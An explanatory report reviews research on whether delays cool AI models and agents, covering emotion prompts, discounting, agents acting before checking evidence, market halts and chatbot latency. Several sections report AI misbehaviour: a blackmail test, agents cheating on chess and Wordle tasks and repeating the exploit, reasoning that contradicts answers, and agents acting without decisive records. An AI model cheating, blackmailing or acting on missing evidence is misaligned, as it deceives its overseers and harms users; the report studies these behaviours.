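When prompted to feel afraid, even mildly, the model almost stopped gambling, however good the odds. When prompted to feel angry, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less than the certain sum. Steering the model with the same emotions shifted its choices less, and it still gambled more as the gamble improved. People respond to fear and anger more like the steered model than the prompted one.

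The model's reasoning explains some of the difference. In an example from Tak and colleagues, the model identifies the gamble as the better choice, then declines it because the user wants it to show fear. This looks more like an actor following directions than someone in a hot state. Step-by-step reasoning could therefore make choices more consistent and also increase the influence of induced emotion, because the model treats the emotion as another fact to reason from. If that fact is still in the context, more reasoning may strengthen its effect.

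A subtler method had much less effect. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models imagine an emotional scene without naming the emotion, and left the scene in the context while the models played the Iowa Gambling Task. In this game, a player draws from four decks of cards over 100 rounds and has to learn from experience which decks are profitable. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money in the long run because of large penalties. The other two pay $50 a draw and make money in the long run.

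The models were GPT-oss-20b, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen3-4B, each running in three designs of AI agent. On average, induced emotion did not significantly change how well they played, but anger had an effect in some combinations of model and design. After a poor first 20 rounds, GPT-oss-20b with induced anger was slower to abandon the bad decks. In the simplest agent design, anger made Qwen2.5-7B settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier and GPT-oss-20b settle later. The Qwen2.5-7B result is strong enough that it is unlikely to be a fluke, even with 12 combinations tested. Settling earlier did not reliably lead to worse choices.

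The two studies used different tasks, so the wording may not be the only reason their results differ. The card game gives feedback after every draw, which may outweigh a scene from the start of the conversation. But "you are afraid" gives a model an instruction to follow, which imagining a frightening scene does not, so not every effect of an emotional prompt is evidence of a hot state. The models were also small, and more capable ones may respond differently.

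### When the user is the one in distress

In ordinary use, the emotion in the context usually belongs to the user. Shin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, tested six commercial models with invented users who were about to make a rash decision. One was an office worker of 29 who wanted to quit and write full time. He had about 500 followers, earned $75 a month from writing and had six months of savings. (The study doesn't give the worker's sex.)

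In a neutral version, the user gave these facts over several messages. In a distressed version, he gave the same facts in the same number of messages but also described burnout and desperation. In both, he then said he was going to quit and asked whether it was a good choice. Another AI model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for how strongly they encouraged him.

| Model | Neutral user | Distressed user |
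|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 |

These averages cover three scenarios, including one about borrowing to expand an online shop. The increase was statistically significant for every model except Claude Opus 4.8, which had a small decrease that could be due to chance. Most models still gave distressed users fairly cautious advice, if the scores are right. Two human coders ranked a sample of the replies in a similar order but scored them about 24 points higher. The differences between the columns are therefore more reliable than the scores themselves.

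The models may have been responding with comfort, without anything like a hot state of their own. Either way, a person who asks for advice while desperate could get more encouragement to act just when a waiting period would be holding her back.

If she came back after a few days and set out the facts plainly in a new conversation, her request would be close to the neutral version. If she reopened the old conversation and asked again, the model would still have her desperate messages in its context. The wait might have calmed her, but she would also need to change what the model reads.

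### Three days with the same text

The most important finding about Claude Sonnet 4.5 for delay is that its emotion patterns are mainly "local". Anthropic uses the word to mean that they represent the emotion relevant to what the model is reading or about to write, rather than a lasting mood. While the model writes a story, the patterns follow the character's emotions, and they may return to the assistant's own when the story ends. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" pattern returned to its normal level once the model had resumed sending routine emails.

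Mythos Preview behaved similarly when, in a small fraction of its training runs, it kept writing a different word from the one it intended. Across 40 examples, patterns such as "stubborn" and "outraged" rose at the first mistake, stayed high while the model struggled, and fell back when it recovered.

This suggests that waiting alone would not cool a model, though that is only an inference. If the same model reads the same text on Saturday and again on Tuesday, its internal activity will be essentially the same, so ten failed attempts or a page of furious messages in that text will have the same effect as before. The model may give a different answer on Tuesday because its output is partly random, but a second run on Saturday could have differed for the same reason.

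Telling the model that three days have passed changes its context. Models learn from human writing, in which people calm down with time, so a note about the date might make the output calmer. But the note would have the same effect if someone added it without waiting.

Something like cooling happens as a model writes. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) tested whether the user's original emotion could be identified from a model's internal activity at different points in its reply, using versions of Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B. The trace of the emotion faded as the reply went on, with anger and fear lasting longest. This fading depends on the amount of text, so a three-day delay in which the model writes nothing would not produce it. The user's message also stays in the context, where a later question could make it relevant again.

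Developers could build an agent that has a mood. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes one that stores an emotional state and carries it from turn to turn. After a deliberate disruption, this state recovered gradually. A version that recalculated its emotional state from scratch at every turn showed no such recovery. However, the stored state changed with each turn of the conversation rather than with elapsed time, although a developer could tie it to time instead.

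### Removing the pressure or starting afresh

If a model's heat comes from its context, editing the context, for example to remove a source of pressure, should cool the model immediately. *CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for cheating by AI agents, includes a chess task whose original prompt asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. When the researchers changed one sentence to ask agents to show their ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. The new sentence may have relieved pressure, but it also gave agents an easier goal that they could pursue honestly.

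Another way is to start a new conversation without the earlier attempts. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of the previous games and a hidden way to find the answer. Two of the five models never cheated, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each did at some point. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. Clearing its memory might break the habit, but it would also erase the discovery that cheating was possible, so a model that then stopped might have forgotten how to cheat rather than cooled down.

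Earlier answers can persist in the same way. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that putting a model's first answer into the context for its next turn cut reversals by 82 percent across 12 newer models. The people in the online ultimatum game may also have stuck to their first answers, which nobody could erase from their memories, but someone can delete a model's first answer from the context and ask again.

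### An experiment that would separate time from text

A test could start with an agent that has failed ten times at an impossible coding task. Researchers would save the context at that point and continue from copies of it under different conditions. They can't do this with a student angered by an insult, because the same student can't hear it for the first time again under a second condition.

| What happens after the tenth failure | What to expect if heat lies in the context |
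|---|---|
| The agent continues at once. | This gives the rate of cheating for comparison. |
| The agent continues a day later with the same text. | The rate stays the same. |
| The agent continues at once, but a note says that a day has passed. | Any fall comes from the note. |
| The agent does an unrelated task first, then continues. | The rate may fall if the intervening text weakens the pattern. |
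| A plain summary replaces the record of the ten attempts. | The rate falls, although the agent still knows what failed. |
| The user drops the deadline and agrees to accept an honest failure. | The rate falls, perhaps because cheating has less to offer. |

The summary would have to contain everything useful the agent had learned, including any shortcut it had found. Otherwise, a drop in cheating could be due to forgetting rather than cooling. Every copy should also get the same number of further attempts. Measuring the "desperate" pattern as well as cheating would help interpret the last condition. If cheating fell but the pattern stayed strong, the user's offer would have changed the agent's incentives without cooling it.

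If the agent cheated in 40 percent of runs when it continued immediately, such a test would need about 350 runs in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 30 percent.

None of these studies compared a real wait with a change to the context. Ho and colleagues came closest to proposing this comparison. They kept the emotional scene in place throughout each game, and suggest that future experiments weaken or remove it after particular wins and losses. Those experiments could easily add a condition in which the agent sits idle for a day.

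## Impatience, further thought and new information in language models

Besides giving heated emotions time to cool, a delay can remove the temptation of an immediate reward, leave time for thought, or let new information arrive. Language models sometimes give impatient answers, and AI agents often act before they have the facts they need. In the experiments so far, though, the passing of time has little to do with either problem. The wording of the question, the amount of computation, and whether the agent looks anything up matter more.

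### Measuring a model's impatience

To measure how impatient someone is, researchers offer a series of choices between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. They often describe the answers with a hyperbola, in which a sum A that arrives after D days is worth

value now = A / (1 + k × D)

The discount rate, k, is higher for more impatient people. One question on a standard 27-item questionnaire offers $31 today or $85 in a week. The two are worth the same when k is 0.25, so k is above 0.25 for someone who takes the $31 and below it for someone who waits. Other questions have different break-even values, and together the answers narrow k down.

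Hyperbolic discounting produces the same reversals as present bias. At a k of 0.013, $100 in thirty days is worth $72 now, so a person would take $80 today instead. If both payments are delayed by a year, the $80 is worth about $14 now and the $100 about $16, so she would prefer to wait for the $100.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave the questionnaire to several models and compared the results with earlier research on people. They also told two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to answer as heroin patients, who tend to discount more steeply than other people.

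| Who answers | k | What $100 in 30 days is worth now |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Claude and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin patient | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin patient | 0.0041 | $89 |
| People in the comparison group | 0.013 | $72 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $57 |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that models discount three to eight times less steeply than people. The lower figure seems to come from comparing a model playing a heroin patient with people who weren't patients. Without that role, the models discount five to eight times less steeply.

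Some models' discount curves also have a shape similar to people's. When OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a different sum one to sixty months later, a hyperbola fit its choices closely. Hyperbolas fit larger models' choices better than smaller models', though this comparison excludes models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

An older comparison, *LLM economicus?* (2024), found instead that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people, over delays from one month to 50 years. The models and the delays were both different, so it isn't clear which explains the disagreement. But there is evidence that a change of method alone can produce one.

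### Patient by one method, impatient by another

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also measured k by searching for the later sum at which a model switched from "now" to "later", up to twenty times the immediate sum. By this method, Qwen3-4B's median k was 0.018, which made it look slightly less patient than people, although it had looked about five times more patient than them on the questionnaire.

Qwen3-8B switched on only 8 of the 27 questions. A missing switch can mean that the model would not wait for any sum up to the limit, or that it would wait even without being offered more money. In one run, Qwen3-8B, playing a heroin patient, chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 that it could have had immediately.

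The order in which options are listed can affect a model's choice more than what the options offer. In another test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the larger sum 94 percent of the time when it was listed second and 17 percent of the time when it was listed first. The model was mostly choosing whichever option came second, so its average of 55 percent should not be read as a mild preference for waiting. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 usually chose the larger sum in either order. GPT-5.4 also responded to the amounts, choosing to wait 62.5 percent of the time for $100,000 and every time for $300,000.

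Some versions of the question had a right answer. For example, if the money had to arrive within two years, only the six-month option qualified. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly every time when the deadline was between one and five years. The Claude models switched to the larger sum as soon as the deadline reached ten years, which leads Rios-Sialer and colleagues to suspect that they were using a crude rule. But the larger sum always took ten years to arrive, so a model that reasoned perfectly would have switched at the same point.

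Instructions can also shift the answers. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, two models that reason before answering, chose later payments when the prompt encouraged them to focus on the future. This is useful if a user wants a patient assistant, but it also means that any measurement of a model's patience partly reflects the prompt.

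### A month that nobody waits

A person choosing between $80 today and $100 next month must either give up the extra $20 or go a month without the money. A model that answers the same question receives nothing, and the month is only a few words in its context. Its discount rate, k, could reflect what people tend to write about money, or what passes for sensible financial advice, without showing that waiting is a burden to the model.

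The results so far fit that interpretation, since k changes with the role the model is playing and the method of asking. People's answers also depend on wording, and researchers often ask them about imaginary money too. But researchers can check a person's answers against what she does with real money. They can't do this with a model, because it has no money of its own.

A model's stated preferences would still matter if they carried over to choices it makes for someone else. An agent that manages a user's savings might sell an investment too early, or lock up money that the user needs next month. Researchers could test this by giving agents simulated accounts and checking whether those with a higher k on the questionnaire sell earlier. They should also vary how the user describes her needs, because an agent that follows her wishes ought to ignore its own k.

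A wait before choosing would not help even a model with a steady present bias, because the question would still offer one sum "today" when the wait ended. The standard theory predicts the same for people. Delaying delivery would remove "today" from the question, and the model might then answer more patiently, but it could do so as soon as someone changed the terms, without waiting a week.

### One marshmallow now or two at the end

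In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) tested impatience through repeated choices instead of a questionnaire. They adapted Walter Mischel's marshmallow experiments with children into a game of 20 steps. At each step, a model could eat its marshmallow, which earned 1 point and ended the game, or wait. If it waited through every step, it earned 2 points. The rules described the steps as minutes, but they were only turns in a simulation.

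Across eight models, 14,025 of 84,540 games, about one in six, ended early. Discounting can explain only some of these. The second marshmallow gets closer with every step, so waiting becomes more attractive as the game goes on, even for a player with a present bias. A player who thinks waiting is worthwhile at the first step should therefore never give in later. Some models did eat at once, in about 6 percent of games on average, as impatience would predict. But roughly two thirds of the early endings came after the model had chosen to wait at least once.

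Randomness may explain many of the later decisions to eat. After the first step, a model that was still waiting had on average about a 0.7 percent chance of eating at each step, which adds up to about 12 percent over the remaining 19 steps. If that chance is constant, a longer wait mainly gives the model more opportunities to eat by chance. But it wasn't constant for every model. In Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small-2505, the risk rose again toward the end of the game.

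Models that gave in late often wrote as if they were tired of waiting. Fatigue was the main reason in about 20 percent of the explanations from the last six steps, and words for desire were about half as common as in the early steps. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models have most likely learned how people describe self-control and don't actually get tired. The game's structure may also contribute, since a player can't plausibly complain of a long wait at the first step.

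The role assigned to the model had a large effect. At any given step, the odds of eating were 8.65 times as high for a model playing a child as for one playing an adult, and 5.6 times as high for one playing an old person. Models playing children mostly wrote about craving, while those playing old people mostly weighed costs and benefits. The results also varied widely between models. Of the early endings that the researchers could classify, 4,545 came from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 15 from GPT-4o-mini. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

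### When more computation helps

People can think about a choice while they cook or watch television, and Imas and colleagues' participants may have done so during their free hour. A model computes only when somebody runs it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which answers without writing out any reasoning first, makes a choice. They could read the choice from the model's internal activity before it wrote its first word. Waiting three days before running the model would not have changed that computation. Asking it for a page of reasoning would take far less time and might change the answer.

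Extra reasoning helps when a model skipped a calculation in its first answer. Tak and colleagues found that models moved towards the option with the higher average payoff when they reasoned before answering. Other habits remained even with reasoning. For example, Qwen3-4B still strongly preferred a bet with known 50 percent odds to one with unknown odds, although nothing in the question suggested that the second bet was worse.

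Reasoning can also make a bad answer harder to change. When Qwen3-4B answered the 27 money questions directly, it would choose to wait for a large enough later sum on 26 of them. When it reasoned step by step, it would do so on only 10. Its reasoning repeated the same phrases about immediate access to money. Offered $31 today or $85 in a week, it mentioned possible inflation and took the $31. It still took the $31 when the later sum was $620.

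This makes the averages misleading. The model's mean k includes only questions on which the model switched, so it leaves out every refusal to wait. The drop in mean k from 0.076 to 0.043 with step-by-step reasoning therefore doesn't show that the model became more patient.

The larger Qwen3-8B became easier to persuade when it reasoned, switching on 12 questions instead of 8. When it reasoned in the role of a heroin patient, it became unusually willing to wait, choosing the later sum on 22 of the 27 original questions. "Delaying gratification might help me stay focused on my recovery," it wrote. Real heroin patients discount delayed rewards more steeply than other people, so the reasoning seems to have produced a story about recovery instead of a realistic imitation.

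Sometimes the reasoning didn't match the answer. Playing a heroin patient, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose $280 in 19 days. On another question, it took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait when the later sum was $925, though it gave almost the same argument for taking the money immediately both times. If a model's written reasoning doesn't determine its answer, a rule that requires more reasoning may lengthen the explanation without changing the choice.

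The marshmallow game tested compulsory reflection more directly. In some games, models had to ask themselves a question before acting, while in others they could choose whether to. The requirement made their choices slightly worse, raising the odds of eating at each step by about 10 percent. The models also gave more considered reasons, mentioning craving a little less often and costs and benefits a little more.

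Bogdanov and colleagues also report that among models that gave in, those whose explanations contained more reasoning words contradicted themselves more often. The rate rose from 0.4 percent in the quarter with the fewest such words to 1.9 percent in the quarter with the most. This is weaker evidence against deliberation than it sounds, because the overall correlation is tiny and the study counts words such as "but" and "however" as signs of reasoning. A model that weighs both sides will use these words, and will also be more likely to write something in favour of each side, which the study counts as a contradiction.

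### Asking again

Another way to add computation is to ask the model the same question several times and take the majority answer, which corrects occasional errors but reinforces habitual ones. If a model answers a question correctly 70 percent of the time and its errors are random, the majority of three answers will be right about 78 percent of the time. If it gets a different question wrong 70 percent of the time, the majority answer will be wrong about 78 percent of the time.

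A second question can expose a language model's habitual error. With a two-year deadline for the investment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose whichever option came first, so it was right about half the time. The researchers revealed this by swapping the options, which changed its answer every time. Asking again in the same order would probably have produced the same choice.

A second review is therefore more likely to help if it changes whatever caused the error. A reviewer could reverse the order of the options or remove an irrelevant role from the prompt. Removing the first answer may also help. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* found that models reversed themselves much less often when they could see what they had said before, which is a drawback if the first answer was wrong. None of these experiments had a separate model review a real decision, so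 they can't show how well this would work in practice.

### Knowing that time has passed

A wait can bring new information, but only if the agent checks for it. Suppose an agent looks up a flight on Saturday and the user tells it on Tuesday to book. The fare may have changed, but the conversation still contains Saturday's price. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which real time passed between messages. The models often failed to account for the gap when deciding whether to use a tool. They sometimes relied too much on old information, which could lead an agent to book without rechecking the fare, and sometimes too little, which could lead it to repeat a search it had made a minute earlier.

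*ChronoState* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to give a model the elapsed time as an input separate from the prompt text, to help it decide whether old information is still usable. An agent could then recognize that Saturday's fare is three days old, but it would still have to look up the new one.

### Acting before the facts are in

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents establish the relevant facts before they act. In one example, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge. Before paying, the agent should identify the right charge, confirm that it is a duplicate, and check that it qualifies for a refund. An agent that skips these checks may still refund the right amount, but only by luck. The researchers wrote 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare, and recorded which facts each agent had established before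 it acted.

The study tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each with two harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent and connects it to its tools. In cases that called for a single action, agents acted too early in 37 to 67 percent of the runs in which they tried to act. When they gathered the evidence first, they usually acted correctly, doing so at least 93 percent of the time in nine of the ten combinations of model and harness.

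Many agents also stopped too soon when the right decision was not to act, ending the task in 22 to 63 percent of those cases without completing the checks that would have justified inaction. Such an agent causes no immediate harm, but doing nothing doesn't show that it had identified the action as wrong.

The agents did better when they only had to judge whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action, with most combinations giving the right answer more than 90 percent of the time. This suggests that part of the difficulty is gathering evidence and knowing when it is complete. The gap was usually smaller when Lin and colleagues compared only the final decisions on matched cases. With one harness, Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on judgement alone and 95 percent when it had to investigate. With the other, it scored 95 and 73 percent.

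Changing the harness can also replace one fault with another. With one harness, GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66 percent of the single-action cases and failed to act at all in 1 percent. With the other, it acted too early in 29 percent and failed to act at all in 37 percent, so its overall failure rate hardly changed. Waiting periods for people involve a similar trade-off when they discourage worthwhile purchases.

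### Urgency, warnings and a missing record

To see how much agents depend on evidence, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the single-action cases and ran them with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash. The agents acted far less often than when the record was available, but still about half the time. The researchers then kept the record unavailable and changed what the agents saw or heard.

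| Version of the task | DeepSeek acted | GLM acted | Qwen acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record is missing | 23 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 23 of 43 |
| The task says the matter is urgent | 18 of 43 | 18 of 43 | 23 of 42 |
| A warning says that missing evidence doesn't mean it is safe to act | 21 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 21 of 43 |
| The agent receives the relevant tool results together | 18 of 43 | 14 of 43 | 13 of 43 |
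| The requester says the record has been checked and is satisfactory | 6 of 43 | 10 of 43 | 6 of 43 |

Urgency did not make these agents act more often, and two of the models acted slightly less often. With so few cases, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The urgency was also generic, unlike the repeated failures that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to cheat.

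The warning hardly helped, although it described exactly the mistake the agents were making. An assurance from the requester that everything was fine restrained them most. It may have drawn attention to the missing record or looked like an attempt to get around a check. Relying on this effect would be risky, because a more convincing assurance might make the agents less cautious.

Agents acted without the record in 66 runs, and in 65 of those they had used the tool that should have supplied it, so their mistake was not simply a failure to look. On average, agents used that tool more often when the record was missing, so many seem to have searched again and then acted anyway. Adding irrelevant records led to about one more search per run, with no clear change in how often the agents acted. A rule that only required a certain number of searches could therefore fail.

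### What the end of a wait should trigger

A person returns from a waiting period with whatever she has learned in the meantime, but for an AI agent, someone has to decide in advance what will happen when the period ends.

The simplest choice is to let the agent carry out its original plan after the wait, which leaves the decision unchanged. Running the model again on the same text may catch a random slip, especially if the options appear in a different order, but this second run could happen a minute after the first.

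New facts can improve a decision, but a wait is necessary only for facts that don't exist yet. The refund agent's evidence was already in the company's records. Making the agent wait three days would not have helped unless it then read them, and it could have read them straight away. But nobody can read the house buyer's survey until the surveyor has visited, so an agent buying the house for him would have to wait and then check whether the survey had arrived.

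The instruction must also cover a late survey. The agents in Lin and colleagues' experiment often went ahead without a decisive record, so telling an agent to check may not be enough. The software could block the purchase until the survey arrives, but if it never arrives, the buyer might lose a sound house. American law does the opposite for gun sales, letting them go ahead when the buyer's background check is late.

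## Delays when software drafts or carries out the decision

Stock and futures exchanges already make software wait. If prices move too fast, they can halt trading for seconds or minutes, and many of the traders they stop are programs. A halt of a few seconds is too short for anyone to calm down or think, so if it helps, it must help in some other way.

### Five seconds in May 2010

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered in one afternoon. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agencies that regulate futures and shares, wrote the official report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010). It gives the sequence of events to the second, in a passage that Mother Jones (2010) reprinted.

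The E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One firm was using a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts. By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000, worth roughly $1.9 billion, while the price fell rapidly. Over the same minutes, "fundamental" sellers, the group that included this firm, sold a net total of more than 80,000 contracts, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000.

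At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure partly eased during the halt, and more buyers came forward. When trading resumed, prices stabilized.

The halt may not have been the only cause of the recovery, since the price had already fallen a long way and might have attracted buyers anyway. But the recovery didn't happen because the big seller ran out of contracts, since more than half of its order remained. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to its usual size, but that far fewer orders than before were waiting near the current price.

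The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, thought the five-second halt had worked because it gave buyers' programs time to send in orders. In its *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011), the committee doubted that five seconds would be enough if bad news had caused the fall. Many trading programs had shut down on May 6 and stayed off until senior staff reviewed and restarted them. A series of five-second halts would give only the programs still running a chance to respond, so the committee asked regulators to consider a longer halt if the short one failed.

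### What a pause changes for a program

A CFTC statement called for "deep breath mechanisms" to deal with computerized trading. A halt may calm a frightened trader, but a program will follow the same rule afterward as before. Its trades can still change if the information the rule uses changes during the halt.

Suppose a program sells whenever the price has fallen in the past second. Each sale lowers the price slightly, which triggers the next sale. After a five-second trading halt, the price has not fallen in the past second, so the program stops selling, although nobody has changed it. A program that compares the price with its level ten minutes earlier would resume selling at once. Both programs respond to prices and not to the wait itself. Language models seem similar, in that their emotion patterns seem to depend on what they read and not on how long they have waited.

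Other traders can also change the information during a halt like the one on May 6, because the exchange stops completing trades but still accepts new orders. Buy orders can therefore accumulate while the price stays fixed. A longer halt also gives people time to intervene. The advisory committee hoped staff would use the five-minute pauses introduced after the crash to correct "fat finger" orders, in which someone has typed the wrong number.

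Whether a halt helps may therefore depend on why the price moved. Research on New York Stock Exchange halts from 1974 to 1988, before programs dominated trading, found that prices tended to keep moving in the same direction after halts caused by news but to reverse after halts caused by order imbalances. If news has made a company less valuable, a halt only keeps its price from adjusting.

### Do markets cool off?

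The new five-minute pauses applied to individual stocks, which gave researchers many more cases to study. In *How effective are trading pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) concluded that the pauses helped traders find a new price but did not "cool off" the market. In an earlier version (2017), they compared 195 pauses on Nasdaq with 1,755 sudden price moves in the same stocks before the rule existed.

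The pauses tended to break the price trend. While trading was suspended, traders placed orders in the opposite direction, and the price implied by those orders settled soon after the pause began. Hautsch and Horvath infer that having a pause matters more than its exact length. But after trading resumed, prices were about twice as volatile as after similar moves without a pause, and they stayed volatile for about half an hour.

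The paused stocks may have had bigger shocks to begin with, which could explain part of that increase. Until April 2013 a stock generally had to move 10 percent within five minutes to trigger a pause, whereas the earlier moves only had to reach 5 percent to be included in the comparison.

In *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, Kasahara and Yamada (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about volatility. They studied 500 of the most valuable companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and found that pauses reduced volatility afterwards and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. Tokyo sets its limits in yen instead of percentages. If the limit is 30 yen for every stock priced between 1,000 and 1,500 yen, a 1,000-yen stock pauses after a 3 percent move and a 1,500-yen stock after a 2 percent move, even if the companies are otherwise alike. Kasahara and Yamada used these differences to separate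 the effect of the pause from that of the shock.

Their order records also show how a pause can change the opening price. On March 13, 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the orders for Toyota shares at 9 a.m. implied a price of 5,850 yen, too far below the previous price for trading to open. During the pause, new buy orders arrived, and trading began at 9:09 at 5,926 yen.

Both studies could be right. Most of the Tokyo pauses happened at the morning opening, before any trade that day, and could end as soon as enough opposite orders arrived. The Nasdaq pauses interrupted trading in progress. The Tokyo study also compares stocks that were all subject to a pause rule, so it would miss any harm that having the rule does to all of them. Even in Tokyo, the pauses helped less with volatile stocks that had been losing value, especially when the whole market was falling.

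### Rushing to beat the halt

Hautsch and Horvath found that volatility was unusually high in the half hour before a pause. Someone who needs to sell today may sell now rather than risk being unable to later, and if many people reason this way, they bring on the halt they want to avoid. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modeled it for market-wide halts. In their model, volatility and trading rise sharply as the market nears the threshold for a halt, and they found support for this in market data.

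*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports that, on one measure, the pull towards a stock's daily price ceiling became six times as strong when the market index came within 3 percent of its halt threshold. That figure comes from a small group of stocks during one market collapse.

The rush can happen without panic. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Dong, Chen and colleagues reproduced it in a computer simulation of traders, and a firm could easily write a program that sells faster as a halt approaches. People may also rush before other waits begin. Korean couples filed slightly more divorce applications in the two months before a court introduced its waiting period. An agent that monitors changes in the law could enlarge such a rush by telling everyone who might want a loan or a gun that a wait is about to start.

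Exchanges still rely on short interruptions. According to the broker Interactive Brokers, CME's Velocity Logic safeguard interrupted trading several times on April 9, 2025, when a pause in American tariffs caused stock index futures to move rapidly.

### Waiting for a chatbot to answer

A chatbot user also has to wait for an answer, usually for a few seconds, and could spend that time thinking. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested what people do during that wait.

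In one experiment, 240 people did three short tasks with help from a chatbot. Some produced new material, such as a slogan, while others worked on advice, such as what to tell a coworker who couldn't concentrate at home. The software delayed the start of every reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. GPT-4o wrote the replies in every group, so a longer wait did not mean that the model had done more work.

The length of the wait made no significant difference to how many messages people sent, but it did affect how thoughtful they found the replies. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated thoughtfulness at 5.8 after 2-second waits and 6.1 after waits of 9 or 20 seconds. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

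Only five of the 140, or about 4 percent, said they used the time themselves, for instance to plan the next question or reread the instructions. All five had waited 9 seconds. The survey asked respondents in general terms how the delay had affected them, so others may have used the time to think without mentioning it. About 9 percent said they changed how they worked with the chatbot, for example by putting more into each message or double-checking its answers.

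So the delay seems to have improved people's opinion of the chatbot more than it encouraged them to think. This could backfire if people gave slow answers too much weight, although their trust ratings did not change significantly.

Tan and colleagues cite two earlier studies with more encouraging results, in which well-framed delays helped people tell good advice from bad and made them rely less on AI. The difference may lie in what people had to do while they waited. People who must work out their own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Tan and colleagues' participants had little to do while they waited for a slogan, and they could not send or edit a message until the reply had finished.

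Tan and colleagues also mention a study in which coloured highlights marked doubtful or disputed claims in an AI's answer. A moderate amount of highlighting slowed readers enough to make them check. They skimmed when there was too little and found it a burden when there was too much. Results from twenty seconds at a screen are weak evidence about a three-day wait, but they suggest that people need a reason to use the time.

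### When an agent runs the errand

An AI agent can remove most of the hassle of a wait. The woman with a β of 0.7 stayed at home because the trip back took effort worth 8. If an agent filled in the second form and remembered the date for her, her effort might fall to 0.5, and she would go ahead.

But almost everybody else would too. The trip stopped anyone who expected a benefit below about 11.4, while the errand now stops only people who expect less than about 0.7. A rule that deterred buyers mainly through hassle would no longer deter them, whether they would have regretted the purchase or gained from it.

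An agent can't remove the hassle of a required in-person visit, such as a second trip to a clinic, but a loan, a subscription or an online purchase may not involve one.

The agent can also change what happens when a person does nothing. If an agent confirms a loan when the waiting period ends, a borrower who has forgotten about it ends up in debt. The waiting period then works as a right to cancel, even though the law hasn't changed.

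Where the law already gives a right to cancel, though, an agent could make that right more useful. The customer with the fitted kitchen never wrote her letter, because writing it took effort worth 8 and she lost only 1 for each day she waited. Suppose an agent writes the letter and she only has to ask, which takes effort worth 1. Waiting a day then saves her (1 − 0.7) × 1 = 0.3 but loses her 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so she cancels on the first day. She may also avoid an awkward conversation, unless the seller insists on phoning her, as dating agencies in Victoria did. But people who expect to cancel this easily may sign more contracts.

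These predictions come from the model of procrastination, not from data on agents. Experiments on shopping agents show a different problem: sellers may find agents easy to influence. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. In each main trial, an agent looked at the pages of two similar products in an online shop and put one in the cart. The researchers sometimes added a line to one page, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that the product would be available for only an hour.

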